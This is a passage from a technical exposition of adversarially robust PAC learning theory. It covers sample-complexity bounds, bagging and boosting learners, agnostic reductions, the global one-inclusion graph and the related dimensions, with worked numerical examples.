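If U(x) contains only x itself, robust learning is ordinary PAC learning, for which Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 that every learner needs order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the worst case. The d/ε term is necessary because a distribution can spread a probability of order ε over about d shattered inputs, and a sample much smaller than d/ε would miss most of them. The log(1/δ)/ε term is necessary because a sample of size m misses a region of probability ε with probability (1 − ε)^m. So no bound that holds for every perturbation map can improve on the 2026 bound by more than a constant factor.

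In this special case, binomial bagging also gives a short proof that ordinary PAC learning needs no more than this many examples, a bound Hanneke first proved in 2016. Kasper Green Larsen had already shown in 2023 that bagging ERM achieves the same bound. Larsen's proof does not cover an adversary, and Montasser's uses a different argument.

A particular class and perturbation map may need far fewer examples, or even none, as with the earlier class of single grid points.

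### Distributions on which robustness requires more data

The worst-case number of examples is the same with and without an adversary, up to a constant factor, but on a particular distribution the two numbers can differ greatly. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x comes from a Gaussian distribution centred at yθ, where θ is an unknown vector of length √n in n dimensions. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of order n^(1/4), much larger than a typical coordinate of θ. Even so, one example (x, y) is enough for ordinary learning. The linear classifier with weight vector yx has an error of at most 1% with high probability, because the noise largely cancels in the sum over n coordinates.

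Now suppose the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. Averaging the vectors yx over m examples gives a weight vector equal to θ plus noise of about n^(1/4)/√m in each coordinate. The signal that separates the two labels is still about n, but the adversary can shift the classifier's score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise does not cancel in this sum, so when the noise dominates, the shift is about r·n^(5/4)/√m, which is below n only if m is larger than about r²√n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that order r²√n examples are enough for a robust risk of 1% when r is at most 1/4. With fewer than order r²√n/log n examples, no learner of any kind does appreciably better, on average over θ, than the robust risk of 1/2 achieved by a classifier that ignores its input.

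This does not contradict the linear bound, which concerns the hardest distribution for each class. Halfspaces in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1, so for a fixed accuracy some distribution requires order n examples even without an adversary. The 2026 results show that no adversary can raise this maximum by more than a constant factor. On the Gaussian distribution, an adversary raises the requirement from one example to about √n, and both numbers are well below n. (The two Gaussians overlap, so the relevant bound is the agnostic one, where Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate.)

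A second distribution in the same paper shows that the form of the classifier can also matter. Each coordinate of x is +1 or −1 and agrees with the matching coordinate of yθ slightly more than half the time, where θ is a list of +1s and −1s. One example is again enough for ordinary learning. Against an adversary who can change each coordinate by an amount of order n^(−1/4), linear classifiers need about √n examples, up to a logarithmic factor. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes the adversary's changes, so it can be learned from one example. A learner that outputs this classifier is improper for the class of linear classifiers. Its only advantage is that it needs fewer examples, since proper learners can also robustly learn halfspaces against this adversary if they have enough data.

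Schmidt and colleagues found a large gap between accuracy on training data and on new data in adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy under attack was almost perfect on the training images but 47% on new ones. Without an attack, accuracy on new images was about 87%. The linear bound cannot explain this gap or rule it out, because the VC dimension of such a large network class exceeds the number of training images. At that sample size, the bound gives no guarantee with or without an adversary.

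## Learning when no hypothesis in the class is perfect

The bagging proofs rely on RERM never making a robust error on its training examples in the realizable setting. In the agnostic setting, these errors may be unavoidable, because two training examples with different labels may share a perturbation even if both labels are correct. Any classifier gives the shared point a single label, so it makes a robust error on at least one of the two examples.

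The learner's target is a robust risk of R* + ε, where R* is the lowest robust risk in H. From 2019, the general method was to reduce this problem to the realizable one. In 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri found a direct method that needs fewer examples.

### Giving up some examples and boosting on the rest

The first reduction comes from work on ordinary learning. *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (David, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2016) turned any realizable learner into a compression scheme. The construction uses a game in which one player picks a classifier that the learner produced from a small subsample, and the other picks a training example. The first player loses a point if the classifier is wrong on the example. The learner can reach error 1/3 on any realizable distribution, so for any weighting of the examples, some classifier is wrong on at most a third of the weight.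 By the minimax theorem, there is then a single weighting of the classifiers under which, at every example, the wrong ones have at most a third of the weight, so a weighted vote is correct on the whole sample.

Montasser and colleagues adapted the method to robust loss in 2019. Suppose there are 100 training examples, and 20 of them form ten disjoint pairs. The two examples in each pair have different labels but can be perturbed to the same point, so every classifier makes at least ten robust errors on this sample. Suppose also that some hypothesis in H makes exactly ten. The learner proceeds in three steps.

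First, the learner runs RERM on all 100 examples and sets aside the ten on which RERM's hypothesis fails. That hypothesis robustly fits the other 90, and no hypothesis in H robustly fits more. There may be several subsamples of 90 that a hypothesis in H fits robustly, and the learner can use any of them.

Second, the learner boosts on the 90 examples. Its weak learner is a robust learner for the realizable setting, run with just enough examples, n₀, to reach a robust risk of 1/3 with probability 2/3. Any weighting of the 90 examples is a realizable distribution, so the weak learner, given n₀ random draws from it, has a good chance of producing a classifier that is robustly correct on two thirds of the weight. The learner combines these classifiers with α-Boost, as in the 2019 realizable algorithm, but reweights whole examples instead of individual perturbations. Montasser and colleagues set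 the number of rounds to 1 + 48 ln s for a subsample of size s, which is 217 for s = 90. After these rounds, for each of the 90 examples, more than half of the classifiers are robustly correct, so their majority vote is robustly correct on all 90.

The vote makes at most ten robust errors on the full sample, and exactly ten here because of the pairs. If RERM had dropped examples only because H was too limited to fit them, the vote might have got some of them right.

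The learner can reweight whole examples because each voter is robustly correct on most of the weight. RERM's outputs may not meet this condition, so RERM alone could not be the weak learner.

Third, the compression bound extends the guarantee to new data. A simpler plan would be to run a realizable learner once on the 90 examples, but its guarantee holds only for random samples, and RERM chose these 90 after seeing all 100. The compression bound avoids the problem because it covers every choice the learner could have made. Here the vote depends on an ordered list of k examples, where k is n₀ times the number of rounds. Because the vote may make robust errors on the sample, the proof also needs Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the robust risk on the remaining examples can be from the true robust risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the vote's true robust risk therefore exceeds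 its robust risk on the sample by at most

√( (k ln m + ln(2/δ)) / (2(m − k)) ).

The vote does at least as well on the sample as the best hypothesis in H, whose robust risk on the sample is close to R*. The vote's true robust risk is therefore at most slightly above R*.

The square root makes this bound weaker than the realizable one. For thresholds on a line, n₀ = 5 is enough, so with 100 examples the list has 1,085 entries, far more than the sample, and the bound gives no guarantee. With a million examples, of which RERM gives up a tenth, the bound is about 0.15 for δ = 0.01. If the vote made no robust errors on a sample of that size, the realizable bound would put its robust risk below 0.05. (For thresholds RERM succeeds by itself, so the reduction is useful only for harder classes.)

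### From an exponential bound to a linear one

The reduction uses the realizable learner only at a fixed accuracy and confidence, so all that matters about that learner is n₀. Montasser and colleagues show that order

(n₀ log²(n₀/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε²

examples are enough in the agnostic setting. One logarithm comes from the number of boosting rounds and the other from the number of possible lists.

With their own compression-based learner, n₀ was of order d·d*·log(d·d*), and the agnostic bound became

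(d·d*·log(d·d*)·log²(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

Since d* can be exponential in d, so can this number. It remained the best general agnostic bound until August 2026.

Montasser then kept the reduction and replaced the weak learner with bagging, for which n₀ is of order d. The output is a majority vote of majority votes, and with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk exceeds R* by at most order

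√( (d log² m + log(1/δ)) / m ).

The dual dimension no longer affects the number of examples, but the two logarithms remain. Boosting must also check whether each vote is robustly correct on each example. Bagging in the realizable setting does not need this check, which may be hard to compute even when RERM is easy.

### Trying every labelling

A different reduction avoids both boosting and compression. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, wanted one explanation for why agnostic learning so often turns out to be possible whenever realizable learning is. For ordinary learning, their algorithm has three steps:

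1. Draw some examples without their labels, and a separate labelled sample.
2. Run the realizable learner on the unlabelled examples once for every labelling that H can give them, and keep all the resulting classifiers as candidates.
3. Return the candidate with the fewest errors on the labelled sample.

Let h* be the best hypothesis in H. The labellings in the second step include the one h* gives. On that labelling, the learner has a realizable problem with h* as the target, so with high probability it returns a classifier that rarely disagrees with h*. The third step finds a candidate nearly as good as this classifier.

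The candidates very probably include a good approximation to any one hypothesis in H fixed in advance, but they need not include good approximations to all of H at once. Hopkins and colleagues call such a collection a *non-uniform cover*. The guarantee for one fixed hypothesis is enough because h* depends on the distribution and not on the sample. The argument therefore works without uniform convergence, which robust loss often lacks.

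Robust loss causes a new difficulty in the second step. Suppose h* is the threshold at 2, the adversary can move inputs by up to 1.2, and one of the unlabelled inputs is 1.5. The adversary can move this input to either side of the threshold, so h* makes a robust error on it whichever label it has. A sample containing this input and labelled by h* may not be realizable, and then the realizable learner has no guarantee.

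Hopkins and colleagues solve this by running the learner on every labelling of every subset of the unlabelled examples. One of these subsets contains exactly the inputs x for which h* gives all of U(x) the same label. On that subset, with labels from h*, the problem is realizable again. Let μ be the probability of the inputs that this subset excludes. A candidate cannot do worse than h* on them, since h* always fails there. On the rest, the candidate may differ from h* with probability up to ε/(2(1 − μ)), so overall its robust risk is at most

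μ + (1 − μ)·(robust risk of h* on the rest + ε/(2(1 − μ))) = R* + ε/2.

The remaining ε/2 covers errors in comparing the candidates.

A large μ leaves fewer usable examples but also allows a less accurate candidate. If the realizable learner needs order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, as bagging does, the two effects cancel, and the same order of unlabelled examples is enough for every μ.

Choosing among the candidates requires the most data. The learner can leave out each unlabelled example or label it 0 or 1, so ten examples allow up to 3^10 = 59,049 candidates. The number of labelled examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by ε². In ordinary learning that logarithm is small, because H can label m inputs in only polynomially many ways. In the robust case it can be proportional to the number of unlabelled examples, and Hopkins and colleagues' theorem then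 gives a total of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε³.

The reduction uses the realizable robust learner as a black box and needs further access to U only to estimate the candidates' robust risk on the labelled sample. It returns one of the realizable learner's outputs, so it is proper whenever that learner is. For example, Hanneke and Shaeiri's projected learner is proper, but its proof covers only the realizable setting. Combining it with this reduction gives a proper agnostic learner for every class with a finite projection number k_p, using on the order of (k_p d log k_p + log(1/δ))/ε³ examples.

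### Why a fixed majority threshold is too crude

Both reductions need more examples than the best agnostic learners do without an adversary. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the excess by applying binomial bagging directly to the noisy sample. But they have to change how the votes become a classifier, because a majority vote can be clearly worse than the hypotheses it combines.

Even without an adversary, a majority vote can have higher risk than every hypothesis it combines. Suppose H contains three hypotheses, and there are three regions of inputs, each with probability 0.1. In region i only h_i is correct, and outside the three regions all three hypotheses are correct. Each hypothesis then has risk 0.2. If the sample has equally many examples from each region, RERM returns each hypothesis on about a third of the subsets. In every region about two thirds of the votes are wrong, so the majority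 vote has risk 0.3.

However large the sample is, there is a fair chance that no hypothesis gets half of the votes, because the differences between the numbers of examples in the three regions and the random differences between subsets both grow like √m.

The same votes can give a lower risk if we change the threshold for outputting 1. Let the *score* of an input be the share of votes for label 1, and suppose half the inputs in each region have label 1 and half have label 0. Within the regions, inputs with label 1 have score 1/3 and inputs with label 0 have score 2/3. Elsewhere all votes are correct, so inputs with label 1 have score 1 and inputs with label 0 have score 0. If the classifier outputs 1 whenever the score is at least 0.3, it fails only on the inputs in the regions with label 0, so its risk is 0.15. A threshold of 0.7 also gives 0.15. Both thresholds give a lower risk than the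 majority vote or any hypothesis in H.

Some threshold always has a risk no greater than the average share of wrong votes, which is 0.2 in this example. If a share p of the votes is wrong at an input, a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1 misclassifies the input with probability p. The average risk over all thresholds therefore equals the average share of wrong votes, and at least one threshold does no worse than the average. The majority vote always uses the threshold 1/2, and its risk can be twice the average share of wrong votes. Doubling is harmless in the realizable setting, where that share tends to zero, but if R* is 0.2 it could leave the learner with a risk of 0.4.

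### Binomial bagging with a learned threshold

Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic learner divides the sample into three blocks of size k. For m = 300 it works as follows:

1. For every t from 100 to 199, take the first t examples and run RERM on each of their 2^t subsets. The score b_t(z) is the share of the resulting hypotheses that give z the label 1.
2. Average the 100 scores to get a single score g(z).
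3. On examples 201 to 300, find the threshold u for which the rule "output 1 when g(z) ≥ u" makes the fewest robust errors. If several thresholds tie, take the largest.

The threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 2, so both constant classifiers are available. The learner does not need to know d or R*. Computing the exact scores is infeasible, so the result concerns the number of examples, not the running time.

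Learning the threshold is easy even with an adversary. A threshold u makes a robust error on an example with label 0 when the highest score in U(x) is at least u, and on an example with label 1 when the lowest score in U(x) is below u. Each held-out example therefore reduces to one number and a label, and the learner only has to fit an ordinary threshold on a line, from a class with VC dimension 1.

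### Bounding the share of wrong votes

We still have to show that the scores are good enough. As in the realizable proof, we remove one example at a time from a fixed sample and run binomial bagging on the others. Let p_i be the largest share of wrong votes at any single perturbation of x_i, and let z_i be a perturbation where it occurs. The agnostic proof adds up the p_i, whereas the realizable proof counted the examples with p_i of at least 1/2.

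In the earlier sample of 100 examples, the best hypothesis makes ten robust errors. A random subset keeps about 50 of the examples, and the best hypothesis makes five robust errors on them on average. RERM minimises robust errors on the subset, so it also makes at most five on average. When example i is omitted, RERM's hypothesis is wrong at z_i with probability p_i, so the expected number of wrong answers on omitted examples is half the sum of the p_i. If errors were no more common on omitted examples than on kept ones, that sum would be at most ten.

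Errors may be more common on the omitted examples, because RERM fits its hypothesis to the kept ones. But the points z_i are fixed before the random subset is drawn, and H can label them in only polynomially many ways. For any one labelling, the difference between the two error counts averages zero, and even the largest difference over all the labellings is on average only of order √(dm). If r is the number of robust errors that the best hypothesis makes on the sample, then for some constant C

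p₁ + … + p_m ≤ r + C√(dm).

On average over the examples, the excess is of order √(d/m). This is small enough for a sample size proportional to 1/ε², but it does not get any smaller when R* is close to zero. To fix this, Hanneke and Shaeiri use a *truncated loss*, which subtracts a small number α from each p_i and replaces negative results with zero. If q examples have p_i above α, the sum of their truncated losses is at most

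r + C√(dq) − αq.

Because αq eventually grows faster than √(dq), this is at most r + C²d/(4α) for every sample size m. Without truncation, the excess grows with m.

The truncated loss ignores up to α of wrong votes on every example. To compensate, the threshold step considers only thresholds between α and 1 − α. Within this range, the thresholds that fail on an example have total length at most that example's truncated loss. The range has length 1 − 2α, so the best threshold has robust risk at most the average truncated loss divided by 1 − 2α. For α = 0.1, this bound is 1.25 times the average truncated loss.

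Averaging the scores over prefixes then gives a guarantee with high probability, by the same forward and backward argument as in the realizable setting. The majority vote over prefix classifiers in that setting introduced a factor of two. Averaging scores avoids this factor because the truncated loss is convex, so the loss of the average score is at most the average of the losses.

Together these steps bound the learner's robust risk by

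(1 + 10α)·R* + C(d + log(1/δ))/(αm),

with a new constant C. A large α makes the first term worse, and a small α makes the second worse. Since α appears only in the proof, Hanneke and Shaeiri can choose the value that balances the two terms for the true R*, even though the learner does not know it.

### A bound that improves as the best risk falls

The result is that, for every class of finite VC dimension and every perturbation map, the learner's robust risk is with probability at least 1 − δ at most

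R* + C( √( R*·(d + log(1/δ))/m ) + (d + log(1/δ))/m ).

Because R* is at most 1, order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples always bring the excess below ε. When R* is zero the square root disappears, and order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough, as in the realizable setting. Between these extremes, the learner needs order

(d + log(1/δ))·(R*/ε² + 1/ε)

examples. For d = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,500 when R* is 0, about 2,900 when R* is 0.01 and about 16,000 when R* is 0.1. A learner therefore loses little when the best hypothesis is slightly imperfect, as long as R* is not much larger than ε.

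As in the realizable setting, lower bounds for ordinary learning show that no general bound can be better by more than a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri take their method for learning the threshold from a 2026 paper by Engelund Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy on ordinary agnostic learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri's argument also gives a shorter proof of the optimal bound in that setting.

The table compares the general agnostic bounds for a class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. The figures ignore constant factors, so only large differences are meaningful.

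| Learner | Order of the number of examples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting with the 2019 compression learner | (d·d*·log(d·d*)·log²(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² | 14 billion |
| Boosting with bagging | (d log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² | 114,000 |
| Hopkins and colleagues' reduction with bagging | (d + log(1/δ))/ε³ | 117,000 |
| Binomial bagging with a learned threshold | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 5,800 |

All four learners are improper because their outputs may lie outside H. The first three return votes or votes of votes, and the fourth returns a thresholded average. No proper learner can be as general, because an agnostic learner must also succeed on the realizable distributions on which proper learners fail.

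## The optimal learner for one class and one perturbation map

The linear bounds hold for every perturbation map, but a particular pair (H, U) may need far fewer examples. Montasser and colleagues gave an extreme case in 2019. The set of inputs is infinite, H contains every possible classifier, and the adversary can replace any input with any other, so U(x) is always the whole input space. H has infinite VC dimension, so a bound in terms of d gives no guarantee. But a classifier that uses both labels fails on every example, because the adversary can always move the input to a point where the classifier gives the wrong label. Only the two constant classifiers can succeed, and in the realizable setting one example is enough to tell which is right.

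*Adversarially Robust Learning*, a 2022 paper by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro on the best learner for each pair of class and perturbation map, gives a more natural example. Each input is an infinite list of features, H contains the halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, and the adversary can change every feature except the first k. Only halfspaces that ignore the changeable features can succeed. These are halfspaces in k dimensions, so on the order of k examples are enough for a fixed accuracy, even though d is again infinite.

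### Shattering under an adversary

Finite VC dimension is therefore sufficient but not necessary for robust learning. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues proposed two smaller dimensions that take U into account.

The *VC_U dimension* is the largest number of inputs whose whole perturbation sets H can shatter. That is, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some hypothesis gives the label y_i to every point of U(x_i), for all i at once. It is 1 in the example with all classifiers and k in the example with infinitely many features. For linear classifiers and Euclidean balls of radius r, it equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale r. A large VC_U dimension makes robust learning expensive for the same reason that a large VC dimension makes ordinary learning expensive. (It also determines how many labels a learner needs when it has unlabelled data as well, according to *A Characterization of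 Semi-Supervised Adversarially-Robust PAC Learnability* (2022).)

However, the VC_U dimension can be zero even when learning is impossible. One example uses infinitely many pairs of inputs, x_i and x_i′. The balls around the two inputs in a pair touch at a single point u_i, and balls from different pairs do not meet. Every hypothesis in H labels the rest of the ball around x_i as +1 and the rest of the ball around x_i′ as −1. The hypotheses differ only on the points u_i, and H contains one for every way of labelling those points. (The published construction has the wrong signs, and its argument needs the ones given here.) No ball can be all +1 under one hypothesis and all −1 under another, so H cannot shatter even one perturbation set.

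To defeat a learner that sees m examples, we take 2m of these pairs and choose one input from each by a coin toss. Let D be uniform over the chosen inputs, with label +1 for each x_i and −1 for each x_i′. Some hypothesis labels every touching point u_i to match the tosses, so D is realizable. After m examples, the learner has seen no example from at least half the pairs. The adversary moves the test input to u_i, and for an unseen pair the learner can only guess the result of the toss. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 1/4, even if it is improper.

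The *robust shattering dimension* accounts for this failure. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_k if each z_i is a perturbation of two inputs, x_i⁺ and x_i⁻, with the following property:

For every choice of labels y₁, …, y_k, some hypothesis gives +1 to all of U(x_i⁺) wherever y_i = +1, and −1 to all of U(x_i⁻) wherever y_i = −1.

The dimension, written σ here, is the largest number of points that H can robustly shatter. It is infinite for the touching balls. If x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ are the same input, the condition reduces to shattering whole perturbation sets, so σ lies between the VC_U dimension and d. Montasser and colleagues proved that every learner needs at least order

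(σ + log(1/δ))/ε

examples in the realizable setting, and the same expression with ε² in the agnostic setting. They did not know whether a finite σ is enough for learning.

### Learners that consult U only at the training points

A learner that is optimal for each pair of H and U must use more information about U than the usual methods do. *Adversarially Robust Learning* calls a learner *local* if it has full access to H but has access to U only through the sets U(x_i) of its training inputs x_i. Adversarial training and the 2019 compression learner are both local. Bagging is too, since it uses U only to run RERM on training examples.

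The paper gives a class H on which every local learner fails. The inputs form columns of three points. Every hypothesis in H labels the top point of each column +1 and the bottom point −1, and H contains every labelling of the middle points. In each column, a coin toss decides whether the adversary can move the top point or the bottom point to the middle. A learner that knows the perturbation map U needs no data, because it can give each middle point the label of the outer point that the adversary can move there.

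A local learner can learn the tosses only from its sample. Let D be uniform over the outer points of 3m columns, and suppose the learner gets m examples. The sample misses at least two thirds of the columns. In each missed column, the learner labels the middle point wrongly with probability 1/2, and a wrong label makes it fail on one of the two outer points. Its expected robust risk is therefore at least 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6.

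The informed learner's classifier belongs to H, so this failure is unrelated to properness. The failure is also consistent with the linear bound for bagging, because H has infinite VC dimension when there are infinitely many columns. With only 3m columns, the VC dimension d is 3m and bagging succeeds with order m examples, while the informed learner still needs no examples.

Some practical defences are not local. Randomized smoothing, for example, classifies a test input by a vote over randomly perturbed copies of it, so it uses the perturbations at test time.

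### The one-inclusion graph and its global version

The 2022 learner extends the one-inclusion graph, which Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1994 for ordinary learning. Suppose the learner has m − 1 labelled examples and one test input. The vertices of the graph are the labellings that H can give to all m inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on a single input. If H allows both labels for the test input given the training labels, an edge joins the two resulting labellings. The learner gives every edge a direction in advance and predicts the test label from the labelling that the edge points to. It errs on an input exactly when the edge for that input points away from the true labelling. The edges can be directed so that at most d point away from any vertex, so the expected error is at most d/m.

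This argument fails against an adversary because the test input is no longer drawn at random from the same distribution as the training inputs. Each perturbation of x also produces a different graph with its own directions, so the learner could give two perturbations of x different labels, which is always a robust error.

The *global one-inclusion graph* avoids both problems by using one graph for all possible data:

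- Each vertex is a dataset of m labelled examples on which some hypothesis in H makes no robust errors.
- An edge joins two datasets that are identical except for one example, if the two differing examples have opposite labels and a common perturbation z. Each such z gives a separate edge.

An edge represents a case the learner cannot resolve from the data, because it has only the m − 1 shared examples and z, which could have come from either of the two remaining examples.

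Two pairs of touching balls give a small graph. Let a₊ and a₋ share the perturbation p, and let b₊ and b₋ share q, where the subscripts show the labels. H can label p and q in all four ways. For m = 2, ignoring datasets that repeat an example, which have no edges here, there are four vertices: a₊b₊, a₋b₊, a₋b₋ and a₊b₋. Each has an edge to the next, and the last has an edge to the first, so they form a square. Directing the edges around the square gives this learner:

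| Example seen | Test input | Edge | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₊ | p | a₊b₊ → a₋b₊ | −1 |
| a₋ | q | a₋b₊ → a₋b₋ | −1 |
| b₋ | p | a₋b₋ → a₊b₋ | +1 |
| a₊ | q | a₊b₋ → a₊b₊ | +1 |

If the learner has seen a₊ and the test input is p, it does not need an edge to choose the label. No hypothesis is robustly correct on both a₊ and a₋, so the label must be +1.

Suppose D is uniform over a₊ and b₊. A learner that sees a₊ makes no robust errors, but one that sees b₊ labels p wrongly and fails on a₊. The expected robust risk is therefore 1/4, as it is for the other three datasets. No learner can do better on all four, because an example from one pair gives no information about the other pair. If both edges at a₊b₊ pointed away from it, the risk there would be 1/2.

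In larger graphs, many inputs may have z as a perturbation, so a single test input can correspond to many edges. The learner looks for a dataset that would explain z and whose edges for z all point towards it, then predicts the label that this dataset implies. Two such datasets cannot imply opposite labels, since they would share an edge, which cannot point both ways. If no such dataset exists, the learner outputs +1. It labels each point separately, so the resulting classifier may lie outside H.

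The *adversarial out-degree* of a dataset is the number of its examples through which at least one edge leaves. An example counts only once, even if several edges leave through it, because the adversary needs only one successful perturbation. The learner's expected robust risk after training on m − 1 examples is at most the largest adversarial out-degree divided by m.

### Why the best directions are nearly optimal

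The 2022 learner directs the edges of its graph to minimize the largest adversarial out-degree. If some learner, proper or improper, has expected robust risk at most r from m examples on every realizable distribution, then the 2022 learner has expected robust risk at most 4r from 2m − 1 examples.

The proof uses any learner A to direct the edges of the graph. Given a dataset of 2m examples, we train A on m random draws from it. For each example, we find the probability that A makes a robust error on it, given that the example is not among the draws. If this probability is below 1/2, we point all the edges through that example towards the dataset.

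Two datasets cannot both claim the same edge. They differ in only one example, so the draws that miss it are the same for both. If both claimed the edge, then on these draws A would have to output +1 more than half the time and −1 more than half the time at the shared perturbation z, which is impossible. An edge that neither dataset claims can point either way.

An edge can therefore leave a dataset only through an example on which A fails with probability at least 1/2. Each such example is missing from the draws with probability at least 1/2, so it adds at least 1/4 to the expected number of failures. That expected number is at most 2mr, so there are at most 8mr such examples. The best directions do at least as well, so dividing by 2m gives a bound of 4r.

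The gain is large for the class that no proper learner can robustly learn. When the perturbation sets are balls, every ball contains points that all the hypotheses label +1, so no hypothesis is robustly correct on an example with label −1. The graph therefore has no edges, and the learner outputs +1 everywhere. The learner needs no data to do this, and the resulting classifier has zero robust risk on every realizable distribution.

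### The dimension and its conjectures

The graph also gives a dimension, g. It is the largest k for which the graph on datasets of size k has a finite subgraph where, however we direct the edges, some dataset has adversarial out-degree at least k/3. In the example with all classifiers, g is 1. If a dataset has two or more examples, they must all have the same label, so no hypothesis fits the dataset after one label is changed. The graph on datasets of that size therefore has no edges.

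A robustly shattered set of k points produces a cube of 2^k datasets, in which each dataset has one edge for each of its k examples. Each edge is directed out of one of its two endpoints, so the average out-degree is k/2, and some dataset has out-degree at least k/2. Hence g is at least σ.

*Adversarially Robust Learning* proves that the number of examples needed in the realizable setting is at least of order g/ε and at most of order

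(g log²(g/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

A class is therefore robustly learnable under U exactly when g is finite. For the upper bound, the graph learner reaches an expected robust risk of 1/3 from g examples, and boosting then lowers this risk as in the agnostic reduction. The agnostic bound replaces ε with ε².

Not every learning problem has such a dimension. In 2019 Ben-David and colleagues found a learning problem with no dimension that finitely many inputs and hypotheses can certify. A finite part of the graph does certify that g is at least k, if we can check whether a hypothesis is constant on a whole perturbation set, which may be infinite.

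In 2022 the best general upper bound on g in terms of H alone was of order d·d*, up to logarithms. The paper conjectured that g is at most of order d, and Montasser proved this in 2026 by analyzing bagging. With the constant from Hanneke and Shaeiri, the argument gives an explicit bound. For each edge, we train binomial bagging on the shared examples and point the edge to the dataset whose label matches the prediction at z. An edge then points away from a dataset only at an example where bagging makes a leave-one-out error, and each dataset has at most 60d such examples. The condition in the definition fails once k/3 exceeds 60d, so g is at most 180d.

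A second conjecture is that, for fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed for each pair (H, U) is proportional to its *full-degree dimension*, a simpler dimension that does not require checking every choice of directions. This is the largest k for which the graph on datasets of size k has a finite part in which every dataset has an edge for each of its examples. It equals the VC dimension when U(x) contains only x. Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed the conjecture as open in September 2026.

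The paper also conjectured that σ is too small to characterise learning, because it can stay bounded while g grows without limit. A ring of eight datasets shows how σ can miss part of the difficulty. Take inputs c₁ to c₄ with alternating labels, where each shares a perturbation with the next and c₄ shares one with c₁, and take t₁ to t₄ arranged in the same way. Let H have eight hypotheses, each robustly correct on just one of these pairs:

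c₁t₁, c₂t₁, c₂t₂, c₃t₂, c₃t₃, c₄t₃, c₄t₄, c₁t₄.

The pairs form a ring, with an edge from each pair to the next and from the last to the first, so every example has an edge through it and the full-degree dimension is 2. Robustly shattering two points would require four pairs that form a square, and the ring contains none, so σ is 1. The conjecture requires a gap that grows without limit. Since g is at most 180d, any family of examples that proves it must have unbounded VC dimension.

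A similar gap exists in learning with more than two labels. Brukhim and colleagues showed in 2022 that the Natarajan dimension, which is also defined using cubes, does not determine which classes are learnable in this setting.

### Why the graph learner is hard to use

The graph contains every dataset of the chosen size that some hypothesis robustly fits, so it is infinite whenever infinitely many inputs can appear in such datasets. In that case, the proof finds good directions for each finite part and uses Rado's selection principle to show that consistent directions exist for the whole graph. The proof gives no procedure for finding these directions.

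Even a finite graph is usually far too large to compute with. With only 1,000 possible inputs, there are more than 10^23 ways to choose a dataset of ten, and the learner has to direct the edges between all the realizable datasets before it can make predictions. To label a test input z, it also has to find every x that the adversary could have moved to z, a step bagging doesn't need, and check whether some hypothesis robustly fits the training data together with x.

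## How many optimisation calls an improper learner needs

Bagging on a random selection of subsamples takes far less computation than the graph learner. Theorists count *oracle calls* to compare how much computation robust learners need without deciding how hard RERM is. In each call, the learner runs RERM as a black box on a dataset it chooses. The size of the final vote also matters.

| Learner | RERM calls | Further work | Final predictor |
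|---|---|---|---|
| Single RERM | 1 | none | one hypothesis in H, with no general guarantee |
| 2019 compression learner | m^d | m^(d·d*) | vote of order d* hypotheses |
| Bagging | d* + log(1/δ) | d*·m | vote of order d* + log(1/δ) hypotheses |

These are orders of magnitude in the realizable setting and omit constant factors, including those in the exponents. The compression learner needs so many calls because it runs RERM on every subset of order d examples, then sorts the perturbations into up to about m^(d·d*) groups. Its final vote is no larger than bagging's, so nearly all of the extra calls go into finding the voters.

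With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Class | Calls, compression | Further steps, compression | Calls, bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3, d* = 15 | 10^9 | 10^135 | 20 |
| d = 10, d* = 2,047 | 10^30 | 10^61,410 | 2,052 |
| Halfspaces, d = 10, d* about 10 | 10^30 | 10^300 | 15 |

The first two rows use the largest d* possible for each d. Bagging needs far fewer optimisation calls when d* is close to d, as it is for halfspaces.

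Bagging can also make all its calls at the same time, because no subsample depends on the result of another call. Boosting has to make its calls in sequence, since each round's weights depend on the earlier voters. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a 2024 result by Karbasi and Larsen that substantially reducing the number of rounds can require exponentially more calls to the weak learner.

Hanneke and Shaeiri's own version needs on the order of d* + log(2m/δ) calls for each initial portion of the sample, and there are about 3m/4 portions. For d = 3 and m = 1,000, that is about 20,000 calls. Montasser's version, which puts hypotheses from all the portions into a single vote, needs 20.

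In the agnostic setting, Montasser's learner makes on the order of d*(log m + log(1/δ)) calls. It uses one call to find the examples to discard, then runs bagging at a fixed accuracy in each of on the order of log m boosting rounds. For the three classes in the table, this comes to about 170, 24,000 and 120 calls.

### Why order d* voters are enough

The full bagged vote averages over a huge number of RERM outputs, and the learner replaces it with N of them drawn at random. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of wrong votes at any one input fixed in advance differs from its value in the full vote by more than 1/8 with probability at most 2e^(−N/32). So 170 voters would give 99% confidence at that input, whatever the class. But the adversary picks its input after the learner has drawn the voters, and can search U(x) for a point where they are unrepresentative. The approximation therefore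 has to hold at every input at once, and there may be infinitely many inputs.

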